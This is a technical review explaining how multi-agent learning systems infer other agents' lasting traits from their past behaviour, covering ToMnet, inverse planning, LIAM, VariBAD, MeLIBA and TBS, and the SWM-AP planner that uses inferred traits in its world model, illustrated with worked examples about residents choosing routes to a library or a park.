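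*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) offers some evidence that a fixed trait vector prevents such drift. Its game characters share one policy with no memory, and each has a constant 64-number persona. Training episodes lasted 128 steps. Over 30 minutes of play, each character made between 119 and 291 decisions, and their routines remained stable. The designers supplied the personas, so the experiment did not test whether a network could infer them.

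Representing traits separately also frees space in the rest of the model's memory. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) note that Dreamer's recurrent state has a fixed size, so information about lasting conditions has to share it with information about moving objects and noise. They added an encoder that infers those conditions from a short stretch of recent experience, which improved performance by up to 96.4% over systems without such information. The experiments involved a single agent and physical conditions such as gravity, so they are indirect evidence about social traits.

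The same system shows why it is useful to be able to inspect what a model has inferred. When Röder and colleagues changed the part of the inferred vector that encoded gravity, objects in the imagined rollouts fell faster or slower. If part of a similar vector encoded a resident's taste for books, a planner could check the inferred value and correct it. An ordinary recurrent state has no obvious number that the planner could check or change.

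Explicit traits are also easy to reuse. If a model clears its memory between episodes, as MA-JEPA does, its prediction for a resident who has turned left twice falls from 0.89 back to 0.5 in the next episode. A stored trait estimate would let the model resume at 0.89. Saving and reloading the resident's whole history would also work, but that history grows every day.

Supplying traits can also change what agents learn, sometimes for the worse. Weis and colleagues found that their agents defected against each other when told in advance whom they were facing, but learned to cooperate without that information. They explain that an agent that has to infer its opponent's strategy adapts during the game, which lets the opponent steer it. When both players try to steer each other, they push each other towards cooperation.

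### When the current state is enough

A trait adds nothing to a prediction if the current state already contains everything the trait would contribute:

π(a | s, m) = π(a | s)

The equation for a policy π and a trait m holds if all library-goers carry book bags and the model can see the bags. It also holds on a morning when roadworks close the right-hand road, because everyone then turns left whatever their tastes. It stops holding when the road reopens, so testing a model only during the roadworks would make traits seem unnecessary.

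A planner who needs only the town's total may not need traits either. With 50 residents of each type, the pooled model correctly predicts 500 left turns over ten mornings. It overstates the variation in that total, giving a standard deviation of 15.8 when the true value is 9.5, because it doesn't account for the fixed mix of types. This is the opposite of its error for one resident's record, where it understates the variation. The forecast of 500 will be wrong if the mix changes.

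### Measuring how much agents differ

The heterogeneity distance of Hu and colleagues puts a number on the difference between two agents, i and j:

d_ij = ∫ D[F_i(· | x), F_j(· | x)] p(x) dx

F is the function to compare, such as the agents' policies or any other function behind the five types of heterogeneity. For each situation x, D measures the gap between the two agents' probability distributions. The integral averages these gaps, weighting each by p(x), how often the situation occurs.

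For D, Hu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability moved times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. With left as 1 and right as 0, turning the park-goer's policy into the library-goer's means moving 0.8 of the probability a distance of 1, so D = 0.8. If the fork makes up a quarter of all situations and the two agents act alike everywhere else, the heterogeneity distance is 0.2.

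Hu and colleagues sample situations from recorded trajectories and train a network to represent each agent's response as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over hidden variables. They then average the distances between these distributions. In six versions of their landmark task, agents in the same group were much closer to each other than to agents in other groups, and the gap widened as the groups differed in more ways.

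Because the distance is weighted by p(x), two residents who differ only in how they react to reminders are at distance zero if nobody has sent any reminders yet. A small measured distance therefore gives the planner only weak evidence that two agents will respond alike to a new policy.

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a test of agents' structural types that doesn't depend on which situations occur. Two agents have the same type if some relabelling of agents, states, actions and observations swaps one for the other and every joint policy has the same value before and after the relabelling. The test sorts agents into types but does not measure how much the types differ. Wang and Lawry prove theorems and report no experiments.

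A shared goal does not make agents interchangeable. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward equal to the first agent's choice. Both want the same outcome, but only the first agent's choice affects it.

Agents with the same structural type can behave differently, so a predictor may need to distinguish between them. In an otherwise symmetrical town, one resident might get a reward for turning left and another the same reward for turning right. If the relabelling may exchange left and right, the two residents have the same structural type, but a model that predicted the same turn for both would be wrong about one of them.

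### Sharing weights among unlike agents

Several experiments test what happens when agents that should behave differently share one network. The experiments train policies, not world models, so they provide only indirect evidence about prediction. But a shared world model has a similar problem if it receives the same inputs for two agents that then act differently.

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used two simple games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for choosing the same action. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs with 16 agents.

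| Game | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared network with identity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents should act differently | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Agents should act alike | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Identity codes helped surprisingly little in the first game. Tessera and colleagues found that training examples from different agents pushed the shared weights in opposing directions. The score improved when they removed the observations and kept only the codes. Their method uses a second network to generate a separate set of policy weights for each agent. In a task where four agents had to spread out, it performed as well as fully separate networks.

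The pattern also appears in more complicated tasks. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) found that a single network shared by all agents beat separate networks in foraging and StarCraft tasks, where agents mostly do well by acting alike, but separate networks did better when each agent controlled a different part of one robot's body. Methods that sort agents into groups and share weights within each group performed inconsistently, partly because the best number of groups varied by task.

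Hu and colleagues use their heterogeneity distance to choose the groups automatically. Their algorithm, HetDPS, measures the distances at regular intervals during training, regroups the agents and gives each group its own network. It performed best or close to best on every landmark and StarCraft task they tried, with the same settings throughout. Training ran at about 71% of the speed of full sharing.

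The measured groups did not always follow the visible unit types. In the StarCraft battle with marines, marauders and a medivac, the agents' policies became more similar, which may help explain why MA-JEPA does well there with one set of weights. In a harder version with the same units on the learner's side, the measured differences closely matched the unit types. So the same agents may need separate treatment in one task but not in another. HetDPS can detect this during training, but it can't assign a new agent to a group until it has recorded some of that agent's behaviour.

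## How can a network infer an agent's traits from its past behaviour?

Most methods train two networks together on recordings of many agents. The first, an encoder, reads one agent's past trajectories and computes an embedding. The second, a predictor, receives the embedding and the current state and estimates what the agent will do next:

e = f(τ₁, …, τₙ)

prediction = p(a | s, e)

Here τ₁ to τₙ are the past trajectories and e is the embedding. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty, or loss, usually −log p(a | s, e). The loss is small when the agent's true action received a high probability.

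Training pushes the encoder to separate the library-goers from the park-goers in the planner's town, even without labels, because an embedding that separates them gives better predictions at the fork. It only pushes the encoder to keep information that improves predictions, so the embedding probably won't capture a resident's love of chess if no recorded decision depended on it.

Researchers call this amortised inference. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and inferring a new agent's traits then takes only a quick pass through the encoder. An older approach, inverse planning, needs no training on other agents but does the computation from scratch for each new agent.

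### Inverse planning

People usually explain an action by finding a goal that would make it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this habit into a calculation. They assume that agents plan approximately rationally to reach their goals, given what they believe. A planning program works out how an agent with each possible goal would act, and Bayes' rule then shows which goals best explain the actions it took:

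P(g | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_t | s_t, g)

P(g) is the prior probability of goal g. To calculate the other terms, researchers often make an action's probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best plan that starts with that action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) explains that a higher β describes an agent whose actions are closer to optimal.

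Suppose the library is three minutes from the fork by the left road and five by the right, while the park is five minutes by the left and three by the right. With β = 1, a resident going to the library turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and one going to the park turns left with probability 0.12. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, seeing one left turn raises the probability that the resident is going to the library from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 0.1 it rises only to 0.55, because a careless walker's turn is weak evidence of where they are going.

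The same method can infer mental states. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal and beliefs together, which can explain why a resident walks to a closed library: they want a book and think the library is open.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) tries to reduce two weaknesses of inverse planning. Inverse planning can require an optimal plan for every possible goal, which is far too slow to compute in complicated environments. It also goes wrong when agents plan badly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses its key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, then finds it can't get any further. Some earlier methods assume that agents can always reach their goals, so they cannot infer the right goal after an irreversible mistake like this one.

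Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a search limit, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. Their algorithm keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to those that fit the agent's moves and extends a plan only when the agent has moved past the end of it. The algorithm inferred goals accurately in many environments, often with orders of magnitude less computation than the method they compared it with.

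Someone must still specify the possible goals, the rules of the environment and how agents plan. This is feasible for eight residents on a small grid, but much harder for agents whose decision process nobody can describe, such as those controlled by neural networks.

### The three parts of ToMnet

ToMnet, a network by Rabinowitz and colleagues, learns from examples how agents make decisions. It separates an agent's character from its mental state. The name comes from "theory of mind", the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

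The character net reads each past episode separately and turns it into a vector. In most of the experiments, the character embedding is simply the sum of these vectors:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

The sum works for any number of episodes and is zero if there are none. It also ignores their order, which suits a lasting trait but would hide a gradual change, such as a resident losing interest in books.

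The mental state net adds a second embedding for the current episode, and the prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state. Depending on the experiment, the prediction net predicts the agent's next action, which objects the agent will pick up before the episode ends, and where on the grid it will spend time. All three nets train together, with no information about the agent's rewards or identity.

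### Random agents, worked by hand

The simplest experiment used agents that ignore their surroundings. Each agent has five fixed probabilities, for moving up, down, left or right and for staying put. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how uneven they are. With α = 0.01, almost every agent repeats one action nearly all the time, while with α = 3, most agents use all five.

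The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents for each value of α. Each network received between zero and ten single moves by an agent and predicted that agent's first move in a new maze. This version needed no mental state net.

We can work out the best possible prediction by hand. Start a tally for each of the five actions at α, and add 1 whenever the agent takes that action. The predicted probability of an action is its tally divided by the total of all five. Before any observations, this gives α/5α = 0.2. After one move to the left, the probability of another is

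(α + 1)/(5α + 1)

| Moves observed | Probability of left next, α = 0.01 | Probability of left next, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Five lefts | 0.99 | 0.40 |

ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact values, although it was never given α. Training encoded the population's habits in the network's weights, which serve as the prior. The embedding adds what the network has inferred about one agent, so it serves as the posterior.

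### Agents from an unfamiliar population

A learned prior makes predictions worse when agents come from a different population. If a network trained on the repetitive agents (α = 0.01) observes one of the varied agents (α = 3) moving left, it predicts another left with probability 0.96 and gives each other action less than 0.01. But varied agents that have just moved left do so again only 25% of the time.

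The mismatched network has an average loss of 5.05 bits, compared with 2.31 for one trained on the right population. Ignoring the agent and giving every action a probability of 0.2 would give a loss of 2.32 bits, so the mismatched network is much worse than no inference. The opposite mistake is less serious. A network trained on varied agents has a loss of 2.02 bits on the repetitive ones, compared with a best possible 0.31, but this is still slightly better than ignoring the agent.

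Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet predicted new agents' behaviour better when the agents came from the population it had trained on than when they came from a different one. Training a ToMnet on both populations largely solved this problem.

If the two populations are equally common, a first move to the left doesn't help to tell them apart, because it has probability 0.2 in both. The best estimate of the probability that the agent moves left again is then the average of the two populations' probabilities, 0.96 and 0.25, or about 0.61. A second move to the left raises the probability that the agent belongs to the repetitive population from 0.5 to 0.79, while any other second move lowers it to 0.05. The network therefore has to infer which population an agent comes from as well as what that agent prefers.

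Mixed training helps only with the kinds of agent in the mixture. A person could easily predict an agent that alternated between left and right, but the calculation above would still give each direction a probability of about 0.5 after a hundred moves, because it assumes that the order of moves doesn't matter.

### Agents that plan

In the next experiments, the agents had goals. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with random walls and four objects. Picking up an object ended the episode, and almost every agent had a strong preference for one of the four. The agents lost 0.01 points per move and planned optimally.

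ToMnet could predict an agent's route and choice of object in a new maze from one full episode of its behaviour. It could also make predictions from isolated moves, and these improved as it received more moves. Even with no moves, it did better than chance because all the agents shared some habits. For example, an agent trapped in a chamber with a single object would pick it up whatever its preference, because it lost points for wandering about.

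Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the cost of moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which made them usually go for the nearest object. This creates an ambiguity, because an agent that picks up the nearest object may like it or may just want to avoid walking. Suppose that greedy agents always choose the nearest object and that the others are equally likely to prefer any of the four. Seeing an agent take the nearest object raises the probability that it is greedy from 0.2 to

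0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

An agent that walks past a nearer object can't be greedy under these assumptions. ToMnet learned to distinguish greedy agents from others using a single past episode. If an agent had gone out of its way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze, but if the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would choose whatever was nearby.

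### Agents controlled by neural networks

The hardest experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents earned points for reaching a subgoal and then picking up a favourite object. Some were blind, some could see a five-by-five area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet received four past episodes and part of the current one.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. They trained only 30 networks for each set and made four versions of each by relabelling the objects, so the test was less varied than one with 120 separately trained agents would have been. The table shows the losses on the test agents, where lower is better.

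| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects picked up | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the true action rose from about 0.33 to 0.48 (first column). Both embeddings helped predict the next action. The character net provided nearly all of the benefit in predicting the choice of object, which makes sense because a favourite object is a lasting preference.

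When ToMnet received the wrong agents' character embeddings, its loss for predicting the next action rose to 1.69, which shows that its predictions depend on the embedding. A network with no embeddings did better, with a loss of 1.12.

ToMnet also revealed that the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, which its designers had not noticed. One group followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the researchers limited how much information the embedding could contain, it held nothing about the blind agents' favourite objects. Those agents can't see objects, so their behaviour gives no evidence of what they like.

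Another test involved false beliefs. When an agent reached the subgoal, the other objects sometimes swapped places, and the agent could see the swap only if the objects were close enough. ToMnet always received the whole maze as input, but it still predicted that an agent would head for its favourite object's old position if the swap had happened out of the agent's view. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps. In a version with several kinds of agent, ToMnet also had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see, a lasting trait that determines which false beliefs the agent is likely to have.

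*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

### Inference from a limited view

ToMnet observes everything its subject does, but a real agent usually sees only its own surroundings. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduces a method called LIAM for this situation. Its encoder produces an embedding from only the controlled agent's observations and actions. During training, a decoder uses this embedding to reconstruct what the other agent sees and does, so the encoder learns which clues in the controlled agent's experience reveal the other's behaviour.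 After training, LIAM no longer needs the decoder or the other agent's data.

In one test game, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, which at first have no agreed meaning. In one episode, LIAM's agent was red, but after seven steps its embedding indicated blue and it headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending messages and observing its partner's reactions, and after about ten steps the embedding changed and the agent turned towards the red landmark. Across many episodes, the decoder identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

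The researchers tested LIAM in this game, in a foraging game and in a chase, each with ten possible policies for the other agents. The upper benchmark was a system that could always see the other agents' observations and actions, and the lower one was a recurrent network with no separate model of other agents. LIAM scored closer to the upper benchmark in all three games.

LIAM's embedding changes at every step and contains information about the current situation as well as the other agent's traits. The method fails if the other agent's actions have no effect on what LIAM's agent observes. Papoudakis and colleagues also used the same ten policies for training and testing, so their results do not show how well LIAM would work with an agent whose policy was not used in training.

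### Keeping track of uncertainty

LIAM's embedding is a single point, with no separate measure of how certain the inference is. A planner could use such a measure to decide when to act, building a library straight away for residents who clearly love books but waiting for more evidence about residents it has seen only once. The encoder in *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden variable. Together these describe an approximate posterior, and the policy receives both.

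VariBAD infers unknown tasks, not traits of other agents, but the same mathematics applies to both. It maximises an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

ELBO = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(new posterior ‖ previous posterior)

In the first term, m is the hidden variable and τ is the whole trajectory, including the part after the moment of inference. This term rewards posteriors that lead to accurate predictions. The second term measures how far the posterior has moved since the last step, so it discourages changes that the evidence doesn't support.

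In one test, VariBAD's agent had to find a hidden goal on a five-by-five grid. It learned to search the possible squares systematically, as an ideal agent would. Posterior sampling, a simpler method, wastes moves by picking one possible location, going straight there and then picking another. By its third episode, VariBAD's agent did as well as an agent that knew the location from the start, whereas posterior sampling needed six episodes.

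*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to other agents. For each agent, its system, MeLIBA, keeps a posterior over a permanent variable and a changing one, following ToMnet's split between character and mental state. MeLIBA learns both variables by predicting the other agents' future actions.

MeLIBA was first tested on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Its opponents would swerve only after it had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on their type. MeLIBA learned the best strategy, which is to keep swerving until the opponent does too, revealing its type, and then to exploit the opponent. MeLIBA's permanent variable separated the three types, while its changing variable counted swerves.

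In a second game, two agents collected coloured coins, and some partners would collect only one colour. The best response was to leave those coins to them. MeLIBA scored 10.1 on average, compared with 7.7 for a recurrent network that relied on its memory alone and 1.3 for a policy that couldn't adapt. Training the network explicitly to predict the partner helped here, although a recurrent network can in principle learn to do this using memory alone.

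The evidence for keeping the whole posterior is mixed. A rival method that gave the policy only one random sample from the posterior did badly in the game of chicken, but it did as well as MeLIBA in the coin game, scoring 10.2. Both games used only three hand-written partner types, which were the same in training and testing.

Unfamiliar populations remain a problem. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that if test tasks differ from the training tasks, variBAD's inference will be wrong and the policy won't be able to interpret the result. A network could then output a small variance around a wrong value, just as the mismatched network above gave 0.96 to the wrong prediction.

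### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

Since then, researchers have put more effort into testing agents with partners they did not train with. A common approach is to train many simulated partners, then train one agent to work with all of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that this agent often settles on a compromise that works fairly well with every partner, instead of adapting to each one.

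The TBS method sorts the training partners into groups and trains a specialist for each. It groups them by similarity, which it measures by having two pairs of agents swap partners and dividing their combined score after the swap by their combined score with their original partners. For example, if two pairs each score 200 points, and the swapped pairs score 160 and 120, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7.

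TBS also trains a network for each group to predict the partner's next intention, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a general network on all the groups. With a new partner, TBS adds up the differences between each group network's predictions and the general network's, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. It can switch specialists at every step. The inferred trait is the partner's group, which is cruder than an embedding but easy to act on.

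Ni and colleagues tested TBS in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together in a cramped kitchen. They used ten training partners and ten new ones. TBS matched or beat the single all-round agent in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. It also had the highest average score of the methods that did not know the partner in advance.

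Increasing the number and variety of training partners helped both methods, but it helped TBS more. This comparison used the most difficult kitchen, with 5 to 75 training partners and 25 new partners for testing. TBS's score depended surprisingly little on how finely it described intentions. Results were similar with 44 types of intention, 11, or only the game's six basic controls, although more detail helped slightly.

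Ni and colleagues trained the new partners with the same algorithm as the old ones and gave them random bonuses for the same kinds of action, such as picking up plates. The new partners were therefore comparable to new individuals from a familiar population in the ToMnet experiments. The results are good evidence that TBS can adapt to such partners, but weaker evidence that it can adapt to partners that learned in another way, and the tests included no people.

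*ToM2Vec* (2026) tries to infer more detailed information about a partner. It trains an agent to predict a fixed number of vectors that summarise its partner's reasoning, so the vectors are closer to a mental state than a trait. Like LIAM, it uses the partner's private information only during training. It also requires both agents to use the same model during training, because otherwise their internal vectors would not be comparable.

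*Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes to infer a teammate's embedding inside a world model. The model would update the embedding as it observed the teammate's actions, then use it to generate plausible behaviour for the teammate in imagined rollouts. The proposed tests, which include Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, would measure how well the agent does at first and how much it improves after a few interactions.

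## Does putting inferred traits inside the world model improve prediction and decisions?

In simulations with a few simple traits, putting inferred traits inside the world model probably improves prediction and decisions a little. The most direct test is SWM-AP, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for the planner and its eight residents. In three tasks, SWM-AP predicted the background agents' behaviour better than rival systems and achieved better results for the group. But in the one experiment with exact figures, its lead over the best rival was smaller than the variation between training runs. None of the comparisons shows how much of the gain came from the traits.

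### The planner's decision problem

SWM-AP is a method for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result for the group. The planner's action is a mechanism, such as a set of building sites or a schedule of tax rates. Each step of the game has four parts:

1. The planner observes the state s. This includes whatever is visible about the agents, such as their locations, and about their surroundings, such as where resources lie.
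2. The planner chooses a mechanism u.
3. Each background agent i acts according to its policy β(a | s, u, mᵢ), where mᵢ is its trait.
4. The state changes, and the planner receives the sum of the agents' rewards, which Zhang and colleagues call social welfare.

The planner starts out knowing neither the agents' traits nor how agents with a given trait behave, so it has to learn both.

A trait estimate is valuable if it changes what the planner does. Suppose the planner can open either a library or a sports hall on one resident's street each month. A book lover visits the library with probability 0.9 and the hall with probability 0.2, while a sports lover has the reverse probabilities. If both types are equally common, the expected number of visits in the first month is 0.55 for either building. If the planner opens the library first, it should open it again if the resident visits and switch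 to the hall otherwise. This rule raises the expected number of visits in the second month to 0.795.

Inferring traits to set incentives predates SWM-AP. *M3RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018) trained a manager that infers workers' minds from their past and current behaviour, then offers them contracts that combine a task with a bonus. SWM-AP combines such inference with imagined rollouts, so the planner can try out mechanisms without imposing them on anyone.

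### Two trackers and a dynamics model

The dynamics model in SWM-AP's world model predicts the next state from the current state, the mechanism and an estimate of every agent's trait, without predicting each agent's action separately. In effect, it learns the result of summing over joint actions, which a planner would otherwise have to calculate.

The trait estimates come from a second network that reads a complete recorded trajectory. Zhang and colleagues call it the posterior trait tracker, but "hindsight tracker" describes it better, because it uses the end of an episode to infer what the agents were like at the start. It outputs a probability for each possible trait. It is not given the true traits, but the researchers set the number of possible traits in advance, and in the team task described below this number matches the true number of types.

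The hindsight tracker needs the whole trajectory, so a planner can't use it during an episode. A third network, the online tracker, estimates the traits from the history so far. Zhang and colleagues call it the prior trait tracker, although it too bases its estimates on observed behaviour. They train it to match the hindsight tracker's output at every step of the recorded episodes.

This imitation teaches the online tracker how uncertain it should be. After ten mornings at the fork in the planner's town, the hindsight tracker can identify almost every resident's type. The online tracker is trained to match that output after seeing only the first turn. Nine in ten residents who turn left on the first morning are library-goers, so the online tracker minimizes its average error by giving that type a probability of 0.9, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. If the hindsight tracker gets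 the types wrong, however, the online tracker learns the same errors.

### The loss and where it comes from

Zhang and colleagues train the hindsight tracker and the dynamics model together. For one trajectory τ, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖f(s, u, m̂) − s′‖² + c × KL(q(m | τ) ‖ uniform)

The first term sums the squared errors of the dynamics model f over all steps, where m̂ is the trait estimate and s′ is the true next state. In the second term, q(m | τ) is the tracker's probability for each trait. The KL divergence measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, and c is the weight on this divergence.

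The second term penalizes confidence. With two possible traits, an even split has a KL divergence of 0, while giving one trait a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of 0.64. If c is 0.1, that confidence adds 0.064 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the total squared error by more than 0.064. If c is very large, the loss is lowest when the tracker treats all traits as equally likely, which makes the traits useless.

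The formula comes from the ELBO, the same kind of bound that VariBAD maximises. The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which holds for every possible set of traits m:

log p(τ) = log p(τ | m) + log p(m) − log p(m | τ)

The last term contains the exact posterior, which is too hard to compute, so the tracker's q has to stand in for it. Adding and subtracting log q(m | τ), then averaging over traits drawn from q, gives

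log p(τ) = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | τ) ‖ p(m)) + KL(q(m | τ) ‖ p(m | τ))

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the final term can only lower the right-hand side. The remaining expression is the ELBO. Raising it improves the predictions and, for a given dynamics model, also brings q closer to the exact posterior.

In the fork example, suppose a resident turns left on two mornings. The log-probability of this record is −0.892, and the ELBO equals it when the tracker uses the exact posterior, which gives library-goer a probability of 0.988. The ELBO falls to −2.408 if the tracker gives both types equal probability, and to −0.904 if it gives library-goer a probability of 1. Both underconfidence and overconfidence therefore lower the ELBO, although overconfidence lowers it only slightly here.

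Three further steps lead from the ELBO to the loss:

- The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, the planner's choices and the changes of state. The planner chooses without seeing the traits, so only the changes of state matter for training the tracker and the dynamics model.
- Zhang and colleagues assume that prediction errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance σ². The log-probability of a change of state is then a constant minus the squared error divided by 2σ².
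- They assume that all traits are equally likely beforehand, so p(m) is uniform.

Multiplying by −2σ² gives the loss above, with c = 2σ², except that the ELBO averages the error over traits drawn from q, while the loss uses a single estimate m̂. The two can differ unless the tracker is certain.

### The training loop

SWM-AP repeats five steps:

1. The planner acts in the real environment, using the online tracker's estimates, and stores the trajectories.
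2. The hindsight tracker and the dynamics model train together on those trajectories.
3. The online tracker trains to match the hindsight tracker.
4. The planner's policy acts inside the dynamics model and produces imagined trajectories.
5. The policy trains on the real and imagined trajectories with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time.

The dynamics model and the policy therefore both take the traits as input. During imagined rollouts, both receive the online tracker's estimate, but the dynamics model was trained on estimates made with hindsight. Early in an episode, the online estimate of an agent's traits may be uncertain where the hindsight estimate was nearly certain, and the dynamics model may have been trained on few such uncertain inputs.

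SWM-AP's imagined rollouts are also unusually long. They cover whole episodes, which last 1,000 steps in the tax experiment, while MARIE's rollouts last up to 15 steps and MA-JEPA's last five. Fixed traits should reduce drift, but errors in the rest of the state still accumulate.

### Facilities and teams

Zhang and colleagues tested SWM-AP in three environments, with three training runs for each.

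| | Facilities | Teams | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background agents | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden trait | Preferences about facilities | Which resource the agent can produce | Skill at building houses |
| Planner's action | Choose a square on the map | Choose one of 14 team structures | Set a rate for each of 7 tax brackets |
| Planner's decisions per episode | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Length of training (steps) | 1 million | 100 million | 500 million |

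In the facility task, SWM-AP had a higher final reward than PPO alone, MBPO and Dreamer, and it reached PPO's final reward in the fewest steps. PPO alone learns only from real experience. MBPO trains PPO on a mixture of real and imagined trajectories, as SWM-AP does, but its world model has no traits. Dreamer has a recurrent state that gives it a memory. SWM-AP also predicted the next state and the reward more accurately than the other world models.

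The team task takes place in AdaSociety, an environment where a planner can change the social ties between agents. Four types of basic resource lie in the corners of an eight-by-eight grid. Each agent can produce one type and store only one other type. It earns a reward for storing a resource only if a teammate produces that type. The right teammates therefore depend on the agents' types, which the environment assigns at random in each episode.

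Putting all agents in one team would include every useful partnership, but a team of x agents incurs a penalty of 0.05 × (x − 1) per step, which is 0.15 for a team of four and zero for an agent alone. The planner first assigns teams after five steps, based on only a few moves by each agent, then reassigns them every ten steps until the episode ends at step 50.

SWM-AP again learned fastest and reached the highest group reward. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent stands where agents make advanced resources. MBPO predicted that the agent would stay there, but SWM-AP correctly predicted that it would step to the right, towards a resource. They think SWM-AP did better because it had inferred the agent's type. This is plausible, but a single example can't rule out other explanations.

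### A town of 32 agents

The only table of exact rewards comes from a larger version of the facility task, with 32 agents on a seven-by-seven grid. At the start of each episode, each agent randomly received one of two hidden traits that determined how distance and crowding affected its behaviour. The planner again made five decisions per episode. The rewards below are means over three runs, with standard deviations.

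| System | Final reward | Steps to reach MBPO's final reward |
|---|---|---|
| SWM-AP | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |
| Dreamer | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
| PPO | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |

SWM-AP's lead over Dreamer is 0.05, or less than 1%, and is smaller than either system's standard deviation. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons, according to a t-test. The lead over MBPO is 0.19 and is much less likely to be due to chance.

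SWM-AP also needed 9% fewer steps than Dreamer to reach the target, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these figures. The choice of target affects the ranking too. Using MBPO's final reward as the target makes MBPO look slow, because it reaches that reward only near the end of its training, while the others pass it on their way to higher rewards.

PPO beat MBPO on both measures, so a world model without traits was worse here than no world model. Imagined experience helps only if the imagined agents respond roughly as the real ones do. SWM-AP and MBPO train their policies in much the same way, so the gap between them is the table's best evidence that some information about individual agents makes imagined experience more useful.

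Individual traits may also matter less in larger populations. If each agent is equally likely to have either of two traits, the share with the first trait has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points among eight agents but only 9 among 32. The planner still benefits from knowing which residents live where, but its initial estimate of the overall mix is more accurate in a larger population.

The extra inference is practical at this scale. On one graphics card, 100,000 training steps took 1.9 hours with eight agents and 5.3 hours with 32, while memory use rose from about 0.9 to 5.1 gigabytes. If each step stood for a change to a real town, the computing time would be minor compared with making the changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that very large populations remain a problem.

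### Setting taxes

The third experiment uses an environment that *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced for studying taxes. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Their utility rises with their after-tax income and falls with the work they do. The planner can see where agents are, what they own and what they earn, but not their skill at building, which determines how many coins they get for a house. At the start of each 100-step tax year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It then divides the revenue equally among the agents.

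In this environment, a hidden skill shapes what agents choose to do. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the study, found that unskilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while skilled ones learned to buy materials and build. In a world with four agents, raising the tax rate for incomes of 204 to 510 coins lowered the earnings of the two least skilled agents, who never earned that much. The most skilled agent responded by buying fewer materials, so the gatherers sold less and at lower prices. A planner needs a model of the whole economy to predict such effects, because a separate prediction for each agent would miss them.

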